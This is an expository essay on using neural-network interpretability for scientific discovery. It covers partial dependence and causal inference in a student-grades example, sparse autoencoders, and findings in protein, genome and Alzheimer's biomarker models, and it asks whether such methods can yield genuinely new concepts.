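For students with a 10 in Portuguese, the average prediction is (40 × 9 + 10 × 13)/50 = 9.8. For those with a 14, it is (10 × 10 + 40 × 14)/50 = 13.2. The better language students are therefore 3.4 points better at math, on average.

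If Laura had everyone's math grade, she could have averaged the grades directly. The network is more useful when the inputs are easy to collect and the outcome is not, because it can fill in missing outcomes. Freiesleben and colleagues advise against the method when a simpler calculation would be more reliable.

The estimate can be wrong because the network is not the ideal one, or because Laura averaged over a limited number of students. To measure both errors, she can retrain the network on resampled data and repeat the calculation. Suppose five networks give 12.6, 13.0, 13.2, 13.5 and 13.7 for the students with a 14. Their standard deviation is 0.43, so the 95% interval is roughly 13.2 ± 1.2. With the real records, most of the uncertainty came from the network. The estimates were fairly precise for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 and poor outside that range, where there were few students.

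These intervals rest on the assumption that training finds the right function on average, and nobody can test that assumption. If all five networks underestimate the math grades of good language students, their estimates will agree and the interval will be too low.

### When the property is causal

The difference of 3.4 points is an association. Laura can't infer from it how much a student's math grade would rise if tutoring raised their Portuguese grade from 10 to 14, because the two groups also differ in how much they study.

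She can remove that difference by averaging the predictions over all 100 students, first as if everyone had a 10 in Portuguese and then as if everyone had a 14. Statisticians call this calculation partial dependence. Half of all the students study for a long time, so the averages are (9 + 13)/2 = 11 and (10 + 14)/2 = 12, a difference of only 1 point.

Whether the causal effect is 1 or 3.4 points depends on the causal graph, which Laura can't get from the table. If study time influences both grades and they have no other common cause, the effect is 1 point. But if students who read well study more because they find studying easier, the extra study is part of how language skills improve math grades. The effect is then 3.4 points, provided the grades have no common causes. If something that isn't in the records, such as help from parents, influences both grades, both numbers may be wrong.

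Freiesleben and colleagues note that partial dependence equals the causal effect if the backdoor criterion holds and the network predicts the averages correctly. In Laura's case, the criterion requires that the inputs she averages over account for every common cause of the two grades and include no effects of the Portuguese grade. Laura can't tell from a low prediction error which of the stories about study time is true.

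Partial dependence also needs a prediction for every combination of inputs. If no student with a 14 had a short study time, the 10 in the table would be an extrapolation. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore prefer to average over realistic cases when the question is only about association.

Even a correct association can be unhelpful. If scientists applied this method to the hypothetical pneumonia network, they would learn only that the metal marker is associated with pneumonia in the first hospital.

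A bigger limitation is that people can only ask about quantities they can already define. Laura could ask about Portuguese grades because the schools had recorded them. Doctors don't ask about single pixels, and Freiesleben and colleagues admit that translating a concept such as "shadow on the lung" into pixels is notoriously difficult. If nobody has the concept yet, as in the situation that worries Boge, nobody can state the question.

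### Equations from data and from networks

The second approach, which looks for meaningful parts, has a precursor in programs that searched for scientific laws. One of these, BACON, from the 1970s and 1980s, looked for combinations of measured quantities that stay constant. For example, let r be a planet's distance from the sun, in units of the Earth's distance, and T its orbital period in years. Mars has r = 1.524 and T = 1.881, and Jupiter has r = 5.20 and T = 11.86. T²/r³ is almost exactly 1 for both, and Kepler's third law is that this ratio is the same for every planet orbiting the sun. King values BACON more for showing that a computer could carry out part of the process of discovery in explicit steps than for the laws it rediscovered.

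In 2022, Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained a network on 30 years of data on the motions of the sun, planets and large moons. They then applied a similar search to the part of the network that calculated forces, and recovered Newton's law of gravitation. They had built that part in, along with Newton's second and third laws of motion, so they knew where to look, and they also knew what equation to expect. Biologists who examine a network trained on protein sequences usually don't have an equation to look for.

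### Sparse autoencoders

Freiesleben and colleagues expected little from examining single neurons. In one image network, the same neuron responded to cats' heads, car bodies and bees. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate such mixtures. An autoencoder of this kind is a second network that turns the first network's internal activity a, a list of numbers, into a much longer list of features f, and then reconstructs a from f:

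f = max(0, W₁a + b₁)
â = W₂f + b₂

Training keeps the reconstruction â close to a while allowing only a few features to be active at a time. In the earlier toy example with two neurons, a shadow on the lung added (1, 1) to their activity and the metal marker added (1, −1), so an X-ray with both gave (2, 0). An autoencoder with one feature for each of these directions would describe (2, 0) as one unit of "shadow" plus one unit of "marker", although neither has its own neuron. The method assumes that the activity is a sum of a few separate features. After training, a person or a language model looks at the inputs that activate a feature and proposes a label for it.

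### Known concepts in protein models

Protein language models learn by predicting amino acids from the rest of a protein's sequence, without being told what any part of the protein does. *InterPLM* (2024) reports that one such model, ESM-2, has up to 2,548 interpretable features per layer, and that these correlate with up to 143 known biological concepts. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) found that the same model combines generic features with features specific to one family of proteins.

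In *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, Hou, Liu and Shen (2025) checked such features against motifs, which are short stretches of a protein with a particular function. Experimenters have established only about 350 kinds of motif because the work is slow. ESM-2's last layer has 1,280 activity values for each amino acid in a protein. Hou and colleagues expanded these into 40,960 features, of which about 46 were active at a time. They added a loss term that encourages a feature to stay active across neighboring amino acids, since a motif spans several of them.

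They then looked for the feature that best matched each of 270 known motifs. The score was the chance that the feature was more active at a random amino acid inside the motif than at a random one outside it. The median was 0.88, compared with 0.80 for a standard sparse autoencoder. One feature matched a motif at the end of a family of signaling proteins with a score of 0.97, and was most active at the amino acid where an enzyme attaches a phosphate group.

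With 40,960 features to choose from, some good matches will occur by luck, so Hou and colleagues left out motifs with fewer than 20 confirmed amino acids. A good match can also be misleading. One feature matched 17 different motifs, all at the end of the protein chain. It was active in 96% of proteins with a known motif there, but also in 39% of randomly chosen proteins, so it seems to indicate something more general than any of the 17.

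All these motifs were already in the catalog, so the study rediscovered them. But 6,421 of the features were active over coherent stretches, while only 146 features closely matched a cataloged motif. Some of the rest may be real motifs that nobody has described, and others may mean nothing. Telling them apart would take laboratory work.

The largest collection of labeled features comes from ESMC, a newer protein model described in *A world model of protein biology*, from the nonprofit research organization Biohub. AI agents wrote a description for each of its 16,384 features. According to *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026), 2,984 features concern sites where small molecules bind and 1,189 concern the chemical reactions that enzymes speed up. The labeling system matches features to known biology in protein databases, so it is much better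 suited to identifying known biology than to finding new biology. A feature for something missing from the databases would probably get the nearest familiar label.

Biohub (2026) says that its map of proteins, organized by these internal patterns, also shows connections that databases had missed, such as links between gene-editing enzymes on distant branches of life. Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026) gives the example of Fanzor proteins, from organisms whose cells have a nucleus, and TnpB, from organisms whose cells don't. But biologists described Fanzor proteins as relatives of TnpB in 2013, so specialists already knew of this connection even if databases had missed it.

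In Biohub's laboratory experiments, 36% to 88% of its compact designed proteins bound to the intended target. These results are impressive for the design system, but the experiments did not test whether any of the 16,384 labels is right.

### Viral DNA in a genome model

*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) presents a model trained on 9 trillion base pairs of DNA. Its developers found a feature that is active on prophages, which are stretches of viral DNA inserted into a bacterium's genome. Biologists have known about prophages for decades, but Evo 2 learned to pick them out without labels.

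Many bacteria store short pieces of viral DNA between repeated sequences, as a record of past infections, and the feature was also active there. When the developers replaced these pieces with scrambled DNA, the feature was still active. They took this as a sign that the model associates such places with viruses and hasn't just memorized viral sequences. That seems right, but the result also means the feature can be active where there is no viral DNA.

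In *LAMBDA*, Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026) independently tested the feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. In some genomes it was active exactly where the prophages were, but in others it was noisy or active elsewhere. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.636. A classifier trained on Evo 2's internal activity scored 0.680, and the best traditional program scored about 0.79. So the feature tracks prophages, but less reliably than its label suggests.

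Lindsey and colleagues also address Duede's point that even a network with random weights computes something from its inputs. They trained simple classifiers to tell viral from bacterial DNA using the internal activity of several genome models, then did the same with untrained copies of those models. The classifiers using GENERanno scored 0.979 with its trained weights and 0.418 with random ones, and those using megaDNA scored 0.910 and 0.260. Some of the information was therefore readable before training, but far more was readable afterward.

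The genome models flagged 305 regions not on the list of verified prophages. After reviewing the genes in each region, Lindsey and colleagues considered 22 likely to be viral and another 92 possibly viral. If experiments confirm the 22, biologists will have new examples of something they already have a concept for.

### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

A finding that may be new to science comes from Pleiades, a model built by the company Prima Mente. The company trained it on human DNA, including fragments that dying cells release into the blood, and on the chemical marks called methyl groups that are attached to DNA. Prima Mente added a classifier that uses Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease from a blood sample. Earlier research had linked the disease to changes in methylation, so the researchers expected the classifier to rely mainly on methylation.

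*Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of networks, trained a sparse autoencoder on Pleiades and traced which features contributed most to the classifier and its decisions. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with the length of the DNA fragments.

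The researchers then put the network aside and trained a simple statistical model on fragment lengths alone. They started with seven measures of length in each of 354 regions of the genome, 2,478 in all, and kept the 11 that were most consistently informative. They trained this model on 81 people, about half of them with Alzheimer's, and tested it on 25 people from a different study:

| Information used | Score (guessing gives 0.5) | 95% interval |
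|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The intervals overlap so much that length may not be better than methylation. The pattern could also come from how the data were collected. For instance, if the patients' blood was stored longer than the healthy people's, storage might have changed the fragments. Goodfire says its methods reveal what drives the predictions but not whether those drivers reflect the disease, and that it hasn't tested any biological mechanism.

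As in Duede's aftershock example, researchers have only learned from the network what to examine, and larger studies can now test whether fragment length predicts Alzheimer's. But cancer researchers already use fragment length, so Goodfire has proposed a new use for an existing concept.

### Causes in the network and causes in the world

*InterPLM* and similar studies rely mostly on correlation, so they don't show whether the networks use the concepts found in them. *From conservation scores to language models* makes the same point about an earlier method. In some protein models, up to 63% of the strongest connections between positions join amino acids that are close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% expected by chance, but this doesn't prove that the models rely on the protein's structure to make their predictions.

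Hou and colleagues went beyond correlation by changing which features ESM-2 could use. From 70% of 412 protein domains, they identified 1,404 features related to protein stability, then switched off the rest. On the other domains, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.61 with measured stability, compared with about 0.43 for the unaltered model. So these features affect the predictions in a way that fits laboratory measurements. Hou and colleagues also used them to design proteins intended to be more stable, but checked the designs only by computer.

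Experiments on a network can establish causes inside the network. In *Causal circuit tracing reveals distinct computational architectures in single-cell foundation models*, Kendiukhov (2026) switched off features one at a time in two models of gene activity in cells and recorded which later features changed. He distinguishes these causal links between features from causal links between genes. When he started from features that already had biological labels, 51% to 69% of the links joined features with a biological term in common. When he started from randomly chosen features, the share was 22% to 26%, still at least 2.5 times the rate expected by chance.

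Even a link that matches known biology could reflect an association in the cells rather than a causal effect. Suppose gene A activates genes B and C. A model could learn to predict C from B, and switching off its feature for B would then change its feature for C. In the cell, switching off B would leave C unchanged. Laura had the same problem with study time, and looking inside the network doesn't remove it.

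*From Observation to Insight* (2026) objects that interpretability research interprets the model and not the world, and calls the record for single-cell models a "more cautionary tale" than the record for protein models. There have been some successes with single-cell models. For example, *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (2026) reports extracting from one of them a map of how blood cells develop, and turning that map into a compact algorithm. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) proposes treating whatever researchers find inside a model as a hypothesis about the world, and testing it without the model where possible.

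### Rediscovery and new concepts

The rediscoveries are evidence that some of a network's parts correspond to parts of the target. ESM-2, for example, has a feature that is most active at the exact amino acid that receives a phosphate group. Duede claims only that, in general, we have no good reason to expect meaningful parts, but for protein models we now have a reason to expect some. These parts are directions in the activity of many neurons, so Freiesleben and colleagues can still be right about single neurons. As with SciNet, the rediscoveries don't refute Boge's claim that a network can predict well without meaningful parts.

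His worry about discovery concerns concepts that nobody has yet, so finding known motifs in a network doesn't address it, however many there are. Researchers recognized the phosphate feature because they could compare it with a catalog. The fragment lengths and the 22 likely prophages don't address the worry either, because they are new facts about known concepts. The same is true of the previously uncharacterized amino acids that may make small antibodies more heat-resistant, which *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* reports alongside factors that biologists already knew. Still, these results show that looking inside a network can direct scientists to something they hadn't been looking for.

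Onkar Gujral, who studies protein models at MIT, told MIT News in 2025 that people could learn new biology by examining the models' internals "at some point when the models get a lot more powerful". King also thinks no one has yet worked out how a machine could invent concepts that its designers didn't specify.

A confirmed new concept would be direct evidence against Boge's worry. Suppose a feature is active on 50 proteins that no database groups together. Biologists study ten of them and find that all ten change shape in the same previously unknown way when the cell is short of oxygen. They predict that the other 40 will too, and experiments confirm it. The biologists would then have a concept that they got from the network and could use without it.

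The first step, noticing that the feature means something, may be the hardest. Automated labeling tends to produce familiar descriptions, and a feature that fits none of them looks much like one that means nothing. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a language model to propose labels and turns each label into a prediction that could prove false. If the label is "binds zinc", for example, the feature should be active on zinc-binding proteins that were not used to choose the label. This test can expose a wrong label, but a person or language model still has to propose the right one.
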